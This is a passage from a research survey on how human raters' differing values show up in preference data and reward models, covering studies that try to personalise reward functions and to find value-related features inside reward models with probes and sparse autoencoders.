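Raters may disagree about which reply is better even when they find both acceptable. Chua and colleagues designed their Malaysian study to detect this. They drew topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and generated prompts on matters where religion, language, region or culture might affect people's judgments. Three language models wrote replies meant to agree, disagree or take a balanced position. Participants explained each judgment in writing.

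The team counts a less popular reply as valid too if it makes sense from some legitimate standpoint (a "frame"), which may come from culture, history, language, region or norms. They couldn't observe validity directly, so they relied on approval by at least two of the three judges and on the written explanations. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three judges approved a reply with practical advice, and two also approved one about the tension between national identity and workplace norms. Training only on the winning reply would discard the second one.

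The main result was that 79% of prompts had at least two replies with majority approval. This is weaker evidence for distinct cultural frames than it appears, because participants approved 65% of all replies. If each approval were independent, with that probability, a reply would win majority approval 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such replies. The high approval rate is therefore enough to produce the 79% figure, and only the written explanations suggest that cultural frames played a part.

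When most people accept both replies, an assistant that always gives the same one treats few users unfairly. Chua and colleagues worry instead that legitimate ways of answering disappear from the training signal. That harm would build up over many prompts, so counting dissatisfied raters on each prompt would miss it.

### Style, values and the choice of prompts

Disagreements about style are hard to separate from disagreements about values. Suppose two replies both reject the premise of a question about why Latinos are "privileged". One makes a general remark about privilege and oppression, and the other corrects the user. A rater's preference between them might concern tone, or it might concern whether an assistant should challenge people. Deciding how technical a reply should be also involves an assumption about who it is for. Ali and colleagues found differences in ratings of sensitivity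 and emotional awareness, which suggest that judgments of tone vary with politics and ethnicity. Treating every disagreement over style as a matter of taste would therefore underestimate how much raters disagree about values.

But a rater can want a shorter answer about necklaces for no moral reason, and length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Whether a style preference reflects values depends on whether it goes together with the rater's other convictions. A rater who accepts long replies about history but objects to long warnings about alcohol may be defending a view about paternalism, while one who dislikes all long replies simply prefers short ones.

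Raters' values can also conflict in ways that ordinary prompts don't reveal but other prompts would. Wang and colleagues report that judgments of harmlessness were fully consistent for 87% of examples in MultiPref, perhaps because most pairs contained nothing harmful. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. For example, a comparison of two secular replies to a bereaved user can't reveal which raters would have wanted a religious one.

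Even sensitive prompts may not reveal disagreement about values if the replies are too alike. Chua and colleagues wanted replies with different positions, but on sensitive topics the language models sometimes gave similarly cautious, hedged answers. Yet a 2024 survey the team cites found young Malaysians split on one such topic, with 49% supporting privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% supporting equal treatment regardless of race and religion. The 1% estimate for HelpSteer2 is therefore weak evidence of how often its raters would disagree over replies that took opposing sides on such a question.

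### Separating values from noise

The simplest useful test compares how often raters agree with themselves and with each other. Suppose a rater picks reply A with probability $q$, which may differ between raters and has an average of $\bar q$. If judgments are independent, the chances of agreement are

$$W = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)], \qquad B = 1 - 2\,\bar q(1-\bar q)$$

where $W$ is for one rater judging the pair twice and $B$ is for two different raters. Subtracting gives $W - B = 2\operatorname{Var}(q)$, so the difference measures how much raters' lasting preferences vary.

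Suppose 60% of votes on a pair go to A. If every rater chooses A 60% of the time, the split is all noise, and two votes agree 52% of the time whether they come from the same rater or different raters. If 60% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, two different raters still agree 52% of the time, but each rater always agrees with themselves.

Published figures suggest that lasting differences between raters could explain little of their disagreement. Wang and colleagues put agreement between raters of Anthropic's data at about 63%. If those raters matched their own earlier choices 68% of the time, like the ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, such differences would account for only 5 of the 37 percentage points of disagreement. The two figures come from different people and tasks, so this is an illustration, not an estimate.

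A good study would wait long enough for raters to forget their answers before asking them again, and reverse the order of the replies. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did both and found raters were very consistent. But they were judging how similar two replies were, which may be easier than choosing the better one.

Repeated ratings identify lasting preferences, which include taste as well as values. To isolate values, researchers would need to ask about the same conflict in several settings, with replies matched for length and format, and check whether the same people take the same side each time. They could also survey raters' values beforehand, since stated values should predict choices. Interviews would help too, because raters may interpret the criteria differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative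 and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both could be consistent in their ratings, and clearer instructions might remove their disagreement.

A rater who chooses inconsistently may still have values at stake. Someone torn between honesty and kindness may choose differently on different days because both matter to them. Two judgments aren't enough to distinguish that person from an indifferent one, but more repetitions across related prompts might be, if the choices shift with what is at stake in each case.

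Adding repeated judgments to an existing dataset would be fairly cheap. In MultiPref, a thousand of them would increase the number of labels by about 2% and be enough to estimate how often raters agree with themselves to within roughly three percentage points.

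## Whether individual reward functions can be recovered from real ratings

Even if a rater has lasting preferences of their own, their ratings may not be enough to tell how their reward function differs from everyone else's. Most raters make at most a few hundred choices, often about ordinary requests and with some inconsistency.

In the most careful test so far, on the Community Alignment and PRISM datasets, personal reward functions predicted raters' choices no better than a single shared one. Two other studies from 2026 report gains from modelling individuals, but one gain is small and the other comes mainly from differences in how people use a rating scale, which don't affect which reply they prefer.

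### Scale use and preference

Suppose three people score replies A and B from 0 to 100, and a shared reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Offset | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Rater 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rater 3 | 70 | 80 | 80 | −10 |

Each rater's score is their offset plus their slope times the shared reward. Raters 1 and 2 give very different scores, but both prefer reply A. Only Rater 3 disagrees about which reply is better.

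With offset $\beta$ and slope $\alpha$, the difference between a rater's two scores is

$$(\beta + \alpha r_A) - (\beta + \alpha r_B) = \alpha (r_A - r_B)$$

A rater's offset cancels when a model compares two replies. The size of the rater's slope affects how confident the prediction is, but only its sign affects which reply the model predicts the rater will choose. A method can therefore predict raters' scores much more accurately without predicting any more of their choices correctly.

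Slopes and offsets also can't represent every difference in preference. A rater who mostly agrees with the shared reward but wants religious replies needs a different reward function.

### A shared part and a personal part

Eldagla and colleagues looked for such functions in November 2026 with a method they call Reward Basis Decomposition. Like LoRe, it builds each person's reward from a few functions that all raters share, but it splits each rater's weights in two:

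$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a reply's hidden state in an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, which the team left unchanged, and the matrix $V$ turns it into $K$ scores. The weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is rater $u$'s personal deviation from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves one reward model for the whole population, so comparing it with the full model measures what the personal parts add. Training penalises large shared and personal parts separately.

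The weights can be negative, unlike LoRe's. Suppose the only function scores religious content, and its shared weight is 0.5. A rater with a deviation of 1 has a total weight of 1.5 and likes such content, while a rater with a deviation of −1.5 has a total weight of −1 and dislikes it. If a method without negative weights found no personal differences, that might be because it couldn't represent them.

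### Predicting held-out choices

The main test used 200 raters from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 English-language pairs per rater. Zhang and colleagues told the dataset's raters to follow their own opinion rather than an external standard, which suits the goal of recovering individual reward functions.

The Skywork reward model ranked 64.0% of held-out pairs the same way the rater did. Reward Basis Decomposition raised this by 3.0 percentage points, but the personal parts had no measurable effect, changing accuracy by −0.07 points with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs.

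Eldagla and colleagues checked whether the penalty on personal parts had suppressed a real effect. Removing the penalty made no difference (−0.12 ± 0.24 points). The personal parts also did not help among the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250.

The variation across runs doesn't include the effect of which pairs happened to end up in the test set. If the personal parts changed the predicted winner on 5% of the roughly 9,000 test pairs, the random selection of pairs would typically shift the measured gain by about a quarter of a point. So a true gain of a full point would have been hard to miss, but one of 0.2 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

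The team also tested new raters by learning $V$ and $\bar w$ from 140 people, then fitting only a personal deviation for each of 60 others. With the shared weights alone, accuracy on these new raters was 66.6%, compared with 63.8% for the Skywork model. Adding a deviation fitted to five of the person's own pairs lowered accuracy to 65.4%. With 50 pairs it was 66.1%, still no better than using the shared weights alone.

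The result was the same for 1,029 raters in PRISM. The shared direction $V\bar w$ scored 63.3%, compared with 59.0% for the Skywork model, but a rater's own direction predicted their choices no better than another randomly chosen rater's. This is a weaker test because PRISM has only about a tenth as much data per person.

Bose and colleagues reported that personalising with LoRe gained 8.5 points on PRISM, with fewer than four examples per person. But when Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe on Community Alignment, it scored 3.2 points below the Skywork model. It had largely memorised its training data, with 99.5% accuracy on training pairs and 61% on test pairs.

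The released code contained a second mistake besides the formatting error that let LoRe recognise chosen replies by their punctuation. It used a column from an internal layer of the Skywork model as that model's reward head. The known errors don't fully explain LoRe's published advantage over a single shared reward model, because the formatting clue should have helped the shared model just as much.

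### Planted preferences

A method that can't detect personal preferences would also find none, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on preferences they had planted.

For one control, they invented 60 personas, each of whom liked some qualities in a reply and disliked others. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,200 replies for them to judge. The personas disagreed on 37% of the pairs. In one run, a single shared direction predicted 52% of choices, while each persona's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a persona's own direction was 40 points more accurate at predicting its choices than another persona's direction. On the real datasets, this advantage was about zero.

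For the other control, they altered PRISM's real data by splitting the raters into two groups and shifting the difference between the chosen and rejected replies' hidden states in opposite directions for the two groups. With 15 pairs per rater, accuracy rose from 54% without the shift to 83% with it. So PRISM has enough data per person to detect a preference of that strength.

Both planted signals were much easier to find than real preferences would be. The personas never contradicted themselves, and the team excluded pairs where a persona had almost no preference. If a fifth of the personas' choices had been random reversals, even equally good directions would have had an advantage of only 24 points. In the PRISM control, the weakest shift in the published results was half as long as a typical difference between two replies' hidden states. If such differences pointed in random directions,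 only about 1/64 of their length would lie along any one direction, so the shift was roughly 32 times the usual difference along that direction. This comparison is rough because real hidden states are less evenly spread. The controls make strong personal preferences unlikely, but weak ones remain quite possible.

The method may also fail to represent the preferences of people whose standards change with the setting, because it fits one fixed direction per person. All the tests used hidden states from one reward model, and training that model on other people's pooled preferences may have discarded distinctions that matter to a minority.

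There is also less data per person than there appears to be. Community Alignment's raters pick one of four replies, and each choice yields three pairs, so 225 pairs probably come from about 75 decisions.

### What the shared direction rewards

Since the shared direction accounts for the whole gain, Eldagla and colleagues examined what it rewards. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of replies that differed in one quality, such as confidence, and averaged the differences in hidden states to get a direction for that quality. They did this for eleven qualities and measured the cosine between each direction and the shared one, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

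With any overlap with the Skywork model's reward head removed, the shared direction still had small positive cosines with confidence (0.07), fluency (0.06), helpfulness (0.05), diversity (0.05) and formatting (0.04), all larger than expected by chance. It had no reliable link to safety or to a concept labelled "values". However, the concept directions for safety and values were nearly identical (cosine 0.98), so the analysis did not measure values separately from safety.

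The concept directions also depended on which language model wrote the examples. When the team gave a second model the same instructions for six concepts, the cosine between the two versions of a concept averaged 0.67. It was 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, which means the two repetition directions were somewhat opposed. Sampling noise can't explain this, because directions from two halves of one model's examples had cosines of at least 0.85. With the second model's examples, the link to diversity was no longer stronger than chance. A claim that a reward model favours "diversity" may therefore partly reflect how one language model writes diverse replies.

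The team also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many features, few of them active at once. On Community Alignment, the shared direction and the Skywork reward head had only about two of their top 50 features in common, but their scores for pairs of replies correlated at 0.75. When the team fitted the shared direction separately to two halves of the raters, the two versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92 and they were almost equally accurate.

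Two vectors can point in different directions and still rank replies in much the same way. Finding a different vector for each rater's reward function therefore doesn't show that the raters want different things, unless each vector predicts its own rater's choices better than the other vectors do.

The "shared" direction is shared only among raters in the same dataset. The direction fitted to PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the Skywork model's 63.6%. The datasets have different raters, prompts and replies, and any of these differences could be the cause.

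### Calibrating scores for each rater

*PEBS*, from June 2026, provides the clearest evidence that individual information is useful, but for predicting scores. The method starts from one reward model trained on all of PRISM's raters. It fits each rater's slope and offset to their scores, then pulls both towards the population average. For either quantity, the weight on the rater's own estimate is

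$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between raters and $V$ is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. (These symbols are unrelated to the drift penalty and the matrix above.) For PRISM's offsets, $\tau^2$ is about 116, and individual scores vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 23.5 points. With five ratings, $V$ is roughly $23.5^2/5 \approx 110$, so a rater's own offset gets a weight of about 0.5. With 20 ratings the weight rises to about 0.8.

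Across 1,394 raters, adjusting both offsets and slopes reduced the root mean square error in predicted scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points, a reduction of 8.6%. Adjusting only the offsets reduced it by 7.5%, and adjusting only the slopes by 0.7%. Offsets helped even after the rewards had been shuffled so that they held no information about the replies. Accuracy at predicting which of two replies a rater preferred stayed at exactly 68.3%, because adjusting a rater's offset and applying a positive slope can't change which reply has the higher predicted score.

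Some of the gain may not come from raters' lasting traits. When the test held out whole conversations, the improvement fell to 5.9%, which suggests that part of it came from seeing how the rater had scored other replies in the same conversation. PRISM's raters also wrote their own prompts, so a low offset may mean that someone asked harder questions rather than scored strictly.

Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope, and it was barely negative. Very few people seem to want the opposite of what the shared reward model rewards overall. The count is probably too low, because the method pulls every slope towards a positive average. A rater with a positive slope can also disagree sharply with the others about one subject.

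*PEBS* attributes most of the variation in slopes to differences in values, because the variation is much larger than estimation error. This shows that the slopes really differ, but not that values are the cause. One person may have a steep slope because they care more about quality, and another because they use the whole slider.

Offsets can reflect values in some settings. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the method reduced error by 9.7%. A low offset there could mean that the rater has a more permissive view of harm. This would matter if a developer used a cut-off to decide which requests the assistant should refuse.

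*PEBS* also reports that a different procedure predicted choices more accurately. Relabelling preference pairs with the corrected rewards and training new language models on them raised accuracy by 8.8 points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. However, none of the test raters were in the training data, so knowledge of their individual preferences can't explain the improvement.

### Asking the same people two years later

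A test on old choices might miss benefits that people would notice when using a personalised assistant. To check this, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) invited PRISM's raters back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked to four assistants side by side without knowing which was which.

The first was the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The second was the same model fine-tuned on the pooled PRISM choices. The third was a personalised version trained on the same choices, but with ten learned vectors for each rater. The fourth was a Llama model whose prompt described the participant. Because the fine-tuning used DPO, the evidence about reward models is again indirect.

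| Assistant | Favourite after the first reply | Rating compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled fine-tuning achieved about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personalisation added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, a small but statistically significant gain. Based on the first-reply figures, about 53% of participants would have picked the personalised assistant if they had chosen only between the two fine-tuned ones. That preference was on the border of statistical significance, and after longer conversations there was no reliable difference in how often participants ranked each of the two first.

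In these judgments, each additional 100 characters in the first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Replies from both fine-tuned assistants averaged about 355 characters, so length probably doesn't explain the gap between them. The assistant with a description in its prompt wrote the shortest replies, which explains much of its poor result.

Each participant held four conversations, including one about their values and one about a controversial topic. Personalisation should have helped more in those two if the personal vectors had captured conflicts over values, but the advantage of fine-tuning did not vary reliably between topics. However, an effect this small would be hard to detect within a single topic.

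Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already adapt to individuals through their prompts. People who keep writing about the same subjects in the same style would get replies that similar users liked, even though the model isn't given their identity. The same could be true of the shared direction in Reward Basis Decomposition, because the hidden states depend on the prompt as well as the reply.

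The team repeated the experiment using GPT-4o to simulate each participant from their profile. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite assistant 40% of the time when it read their real conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When it held its own conversations, GPT-4o also ranked the first-listed assistant best in 45% of trials and the last-listed assistant best in 7%.

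Simulated users recovered the broad ranking of the four assistants. But when they judged the real conversations, they ranked pooled fine-tuning above personalised fine-tuning, the reverse of the human result, so they are a poor guide to whether personalisation helps real individuals. This weakens the many results for personalised reward models that rely on simulated users alone.

### Whether the results conflict

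Most of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate how raters use the scale from what they prefer. Most of the gain in *PEBS* comes from offsets, which cancel out in the comparisons that Eldagla and colleagues studied. Positive slopes can't change the predicted winner, so that study's accuracy measure would miss them too. The small gain in *PRISM-X* is also compatible with the null result, because *PRISM-X* trained the language model itself as well as vectors for each person, and participants judged new replies written with those vectors.

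The results of Movva and colleagues are harder to reconcile, because they found individual differences in Community Alignment itself. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe how the replies in each pair differed, then estimated how much each feature's effect varied between raters. The most divisive feature was whether a reply used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each rater a personal weight on this feature alone, learned from up to 16 of their conversations, raised the AUROC on their other choices by as much as 1.1%.

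The difference in method probably explains why Movva and colleagues found a signal and Eldagla and colleagues did not. With eight functions, Reward Basis Decomposition has to learn a matrix of 32,768 numbers from roughly 27,000 training pairs, as well as eight weights for each rater. Movva and colleagues had already identified a divisive feature and had to estimate only one number per person, with the population average as a starting guess. Reward Basis Decomposition may therefore have missed a weak but real difference in taste.

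Knowing exactly which raters have such a taste would improve predictions only slightly. If formatting decided one pair in ten and 18% of raters had the opposite formatting preference to everyone else, identifying them would raise accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

Real ratings therefore seem to contain some recoverable individual preferences, but the clearest example concerns formatting. None of these studies recovered reward functions that reflect individual raters' values. Movva and colleagues chose to personalise formatting because it carries less risk than political or moral content. A better test for values than searching for a whole reward function would be to fit one weight per rater to a feature such as religious content, using prompts where the replies clearly differ on that feature.

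## What interpretability tools find inside reward models

Estimating how much weight each rater gives to religious content requires a way to measure that content in a reply. Interpretability researchers look for such measures inside neural networks, where a pattern in the hidden state may correspond to a concept people can name. Another method, scoring every possible one-word reply, uses only a reward model's outputs.

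So far, researchers have found features inside reward models that correspond to topics, such as programming, and qualities, such as harmlessness, but none that corresponds to a particular group of raters. The clearest link between features and individual raters comes from an analysis of preference data, not of a reward model's hidden states. Indirect evidence also suggests that hidden states contain information about disagreement that the model's reward scores lack.

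### What a trace of disagreement would look like

With a linear reward head, a reply's score is $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $w$ is the head's weights. The score depends on only one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so two hidden states can differ greatly and still get the same score.

Suppose the hidden state had three entries, for quality, religious content and how much raters disagree, and the reward head's weights were (1, 0, 0). A religious reply at (2, 1, 1) and a neutral one at (2, 0, 0) would both score 2. A probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) could still detect that raters disagree about the religious reply, and this would be one internal trace of their differing values.

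The weights of a reward model's head aren't enough to identify a feature that some raters reward and others penalise. If 60% of raters always choose the religious reply over an otherwise equal secular one, Bradley–Terry training gives religious content a weight of about 0.41. It gives the same weight to a feature that every rater slightly prefers and chooses 60% of the time. If raters split evenly, the weight is zero, as it is for a feature nobody notices. To find contested features, researchers have to know which ratings came from the same person.

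### Naming and changing features

A sparse autoencoder converts a hidden state $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from the list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the few largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to a single idea.

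In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called SARM from such features. They trained the autoencoder on web text, using hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at once. They then discarded the layers above the middle one, froze the encoder, and trained the layers below and a linear head on ordinary preference pairs. A reply's score is the sum of its feature activations, each multiplied by its own weight.

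The team named each feature by collecting passages that activated it and asking GPT-4o what the passages had in common. One feature was named "calculations and programming" and another "ethical considerations". They changed what SARM rewards by editing a feature's weight. If a feature has an activation of 2 on a reply, lowering its weight from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers that reply's score by 2 and doesn't affect the scores of replies without the feature. Editing the weights of safety features shifted the scores on the targeted data and barely changed them elsewhere.

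SARM computes its score only from its features, so they affect the reward. But they correspond to the topic and quality of the text, not to the people who rated it. Each training pair records only which reply was preferred, so a large minority of raters may dislike what a positively weighted feature represents.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, instead inspected reward models without rebuilding them. They trained two small Llama models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on hidden states three-quarters of the way through the network. For each feature $i$, they added up its activations on all chosen replies ($h_i^+$) and all rejected ones ($h_i^-$) and calculated

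$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$, the average total activation per feature, keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. With totals of 300 and 100 and $C = 100$, the score is 0.4.

GPT-4o rated the features with the most extreme scores for relevance to safety, and 32 got the top rating. On a separate random sample of 500 features, its ratings matched human ones more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points out of five. The team then used the 32 features to find the training pairs that most strongly favoured safe replies, reversed those pairs' labels and trained new reward models. Accuracy on safety tests fell substantially, while accuracy on ordinary chat hardly changed, which suggests that the data found with these features affects what a reward model rewards.

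Ranking features by the size of this score would miss contested values, because it selects features that raters agree about. If raters are evenly split on a feature, its totals on chosen and rejected replies are equal and its score is zero. With a 60–40 split and the same overall activation as in the example above, the score is only 0.16.

### How names can mislead

The top-ranked feature in SAFER shows why automatic names need checking. GPT-4o described it as harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, but its score is +0.59, which by the formula means it is more active on the chosen replies. The feature may be active on refusals that mention harmful content, or the published figure may leave out a minus sign, so the name alone doesn't settle whether the feature marks harmful replies or refusals.

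Feature names can also be too loose to identify a value. *SparseRM* (2025) lists features behind a preference for truthful answers in a Gemma model. Their automatically generated names include "WRONG, untrue remarks" but also "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". A feature for joking could track falsehood in one dataset and tone in another. The underlying difficulty, described in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), is that the options people choose between usually differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference drove the choice.

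### Probing for qualities and preferences

Researchers who know what they are looking for can train a probe for it. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze each reward model and trained a linear classifier on its hidden states, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled replies per quality.

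In the easier version of the test, one reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6% across the six qualities, while a baseline using the same Llama model averaged 75.2%. On harmlessness, the reward model scored 90.9% and the baseline 80.4%. Extensive preference training therefore seems to add information, but probes could also read much of it from the baseline. No reward model ranked high on all six qualities.

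Some of the accuracies may be weak evidence about hidden states. The probes for five reward models built on Llama, Mistral and Gemma all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that they gave every reply the more common label.

Huo and colleagues also studied which qualities a reward model relies on when it scores a particular reply. They clustered the hidden states of labelled replies and measured how far a new reply lay from the centre of each cluster. A request for instructions on making a pipe bomb lay close to the centres for harmlessness, and they took this to mean that its reward depended on harmlessness. But distance measures only what a reply resembles, so a reply about bombs would lie near those centres even if the reward head gave harm no weight.

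The distances did help in training. When the team trained an assistant with PPO and ignored replies far from every centre, it won 62.5% of comparisons against the starting model, versus 57.3% with standard training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of replies at random. Scores for unfamiliar replies are probably less reliable, but the distances don't indicate which values those scores reflect. The probes can't identify whose standard a hidden state follows either, because they learn from one label per reply.

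In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) grouped PRISM conversations by the raters' location and age, and compared language models' hidden states for chosen and rejected replies. In pretrained models, the average hidden states for the two kinds of reply were clearly different. In versions tuned to follow instructions and preferences, the difference was much smaller or absent, although tuning tended to increase it on standard preference datasets. They conclude that tuning on mainstream preferences erases information about other people's preferences.

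If Galatolo and Beloucif are right, a reward model built on a tuned chat model starts with less information about minority preferences than one built on the pretrained version. The evidence is preliminary, because a probe can still separate the replies even when their averages move closer together. They also studied ordinary language models, not reward models.

Their other experiments show that a model's hidden states can hold information missing from its output. A probe trained on 500 labelled pairs predicted 57–62% of choices in Anthropic's data. When the researchers asked language models to judge such pairs directly, even a 14-billion-parameter model did no better than chance.

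### Disagreement in a frozen reward model

None of these probes tested for disagreement itself, and the best available evidence on it is indirect. Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the frozen hidden states of FsfairX, a single-score reward model, and the diffusion model could partly identify which replies had divided raters.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether FsfairX represents disagreement but loses this information in its score. The old score might already contain it. On a five-point scale, ratings with an average of $m$ have a variance of at most $(5-m)(m-1)$. The limit is 4 for an average of 3 but only 0.76 for an average of 4.8, so raters can disagree more about middling replies than about excellent ones. A model given only the old score could therefore predict some disagreement.

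The necessary control is to train the same diffusion model on the old score alone. If the full hidden state predicts disagreement clearly better than the score does, among replies with similar average ratings, then the score discards some information about disagreement. Repeating the test with hidden states from the Llama model before its reward training would show where that information came from. If those worked equally well, the network may simply detect the kinds of text that people argue about, whatever the raters in its training data thought.

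The distributional models that Zhang and colleagues used to detect diverging pairs can't be used to answer this question. They were trained on every rater's label, so they could have learned the information from those labels.

Eldagla and colleagues found no directions specific to individual raters in a reward model's hidden states that improved predictions for real raters. Even when hidden states reveal disagreement, then, it may not be possible to tell from them who takes which side.

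### Information present and information used

A probe can succeed on information that has no effect on the score. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 that predicts disagreement, removing it from the final hidden state changes the score by

$$\Delta r = -(v \cdot h)(w \cdot v)$$

When $v$ is perpendicular to the head's weights, $w \cdot v = 0$ and the score does not change. Developers could still train a second head to use that direction, but an assistant trained on the original scores would not benefit from it.

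*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software for comparing what a network's components contain with what they do. Attribution splits the score exactly into one contribution from each component, which is possible because the final hidden state is the sum of all the components' outputs. Patching tests a component's effect by running the network on the preferred reply, swapping in that component's activations from the rejected reply, and recording how much the score changes.

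Attribution and patching ranked the components differently. In Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, for one pair of replies testing helpfulness, attribution showed the largest contribution coming from the last feed-forward block, at 5.6 points. Patching the late blocks had almost no effect, but patching the first block changed the score by about 30 points. Over all 64 components, the rank correlation between the two methods averaged −0.26 for this model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, a reward model that combines 19 objectives. These averages are rough because the comparison used only three pairs of replies per model.

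Nadaf argues that other components can compensate when a late one changes, whereas everything downstream depends on the early ones. This can't fully explain the result for the last block, because no later component can compensate for it. Perhaps the last block contributed about the same amount to both replies' scores, so swapping its activations made little difference. Either way, a component's large contribution to the score doesn't show that it determines which reply scores higher.

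The software also measures whether concept directions align with the reward head's weights. For the Skywork model, all six directions Nadaf tested had positive cosines with those weights, including near-opposites such as confidence (0.26) and hedging (0.25). Yet when the model scored two pairs of replies, it gave the more confident versions lower scores. The directions probably capture something besides the concepts they are named after. Eldagla and colleagues found that the directions also depend on which language model wrote the example texts.

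Adding a concept direction to the hidden state raised the Skywork score linearly, which Nadaf takes as strong evidence that the network represents the concept as a direction. But the slope was about 2.9 times the cosine for every concept. A constant ratio follows from simple algebra if the direction is added just before the reward head, so the slopes add little to what the cosines already show.

Nadaf also looked for conflict between helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The directions for these qualities pointed broadly the same way in both reward models, with cosines from 0.34 to 0.95. However, the test pairs came from RewardBench, which designates one winner per pair, so conflicts between raters can't appear in the data.

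### Features that divide raters

Movva and colleagues do connect features to people, but their method works on the text of the replies. For each pair of replies, they subtract one reply's text embedding (a vector that summarises its meaning) from the other's, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model names each feature, and the team keeps a name only if a second model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

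Across seven datasets, these features predicted raters' choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. In Community Alignment, 60% of raters' written explanations for their choices matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The same feature could have opposite effects in different datasets. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A developer who merges the two datasets trains one reward model on both standards. The prompts also differ, so the contrast may partly reflect what people asked for.

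Within Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues measured how much each feature divides raters with this model:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

Here $\beta_{j,a}$ is the effect of feature $j$ on rater $a$'s choices, $\beta_j$ is the average effect, and $\tau_j$ measures how much the effect varies between raters. $\beta_j$ is near zero both for a feature that nobody cares about and for one that half the raters like and half dislike, but $\tau_j$ is near zero for the first and large for the second. A reward head's weights can't distinguish these two cases. Raters differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs over lists, where $\tau_j$ was 0.42, and the next largest $\tau_j$ was 0.22. Some other effects varied with raters' country, gender or politics.

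Readers can infer the wrong value even from a well-tested name. Replies that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win in Community Alignment, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. The raters seem to have disliked the digression, but a reward model could learn to penalise replies about sustainability even when it is relevant.

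Movva and colleagues also tested whether a feature found in the data affects a trained reward model. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for the model trained before the reversal and 25% for guessing, and its other abilities did not suffer. Ratings involving that feature clearly influence what the reward model prefers, whether or not its hidden states contain a matching feature.

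### What reward models memorise

A reward model could also absorb traits of its raters without anyone telling it who they are. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for signs of this by training a reward model with a billion parameters on 25 random subsets of PRISM, and doing the same for Community Alignment. They kept each rater's pairs together, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from the other five. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that training on a pair makes to the predicted probability $p$ of the rater's actual choice:

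$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair in training data}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair held out}]$$

If the 20 models give the rater's choice an average probability of 90% and the other five give it 55%, the pair's memorisation is 0.35.

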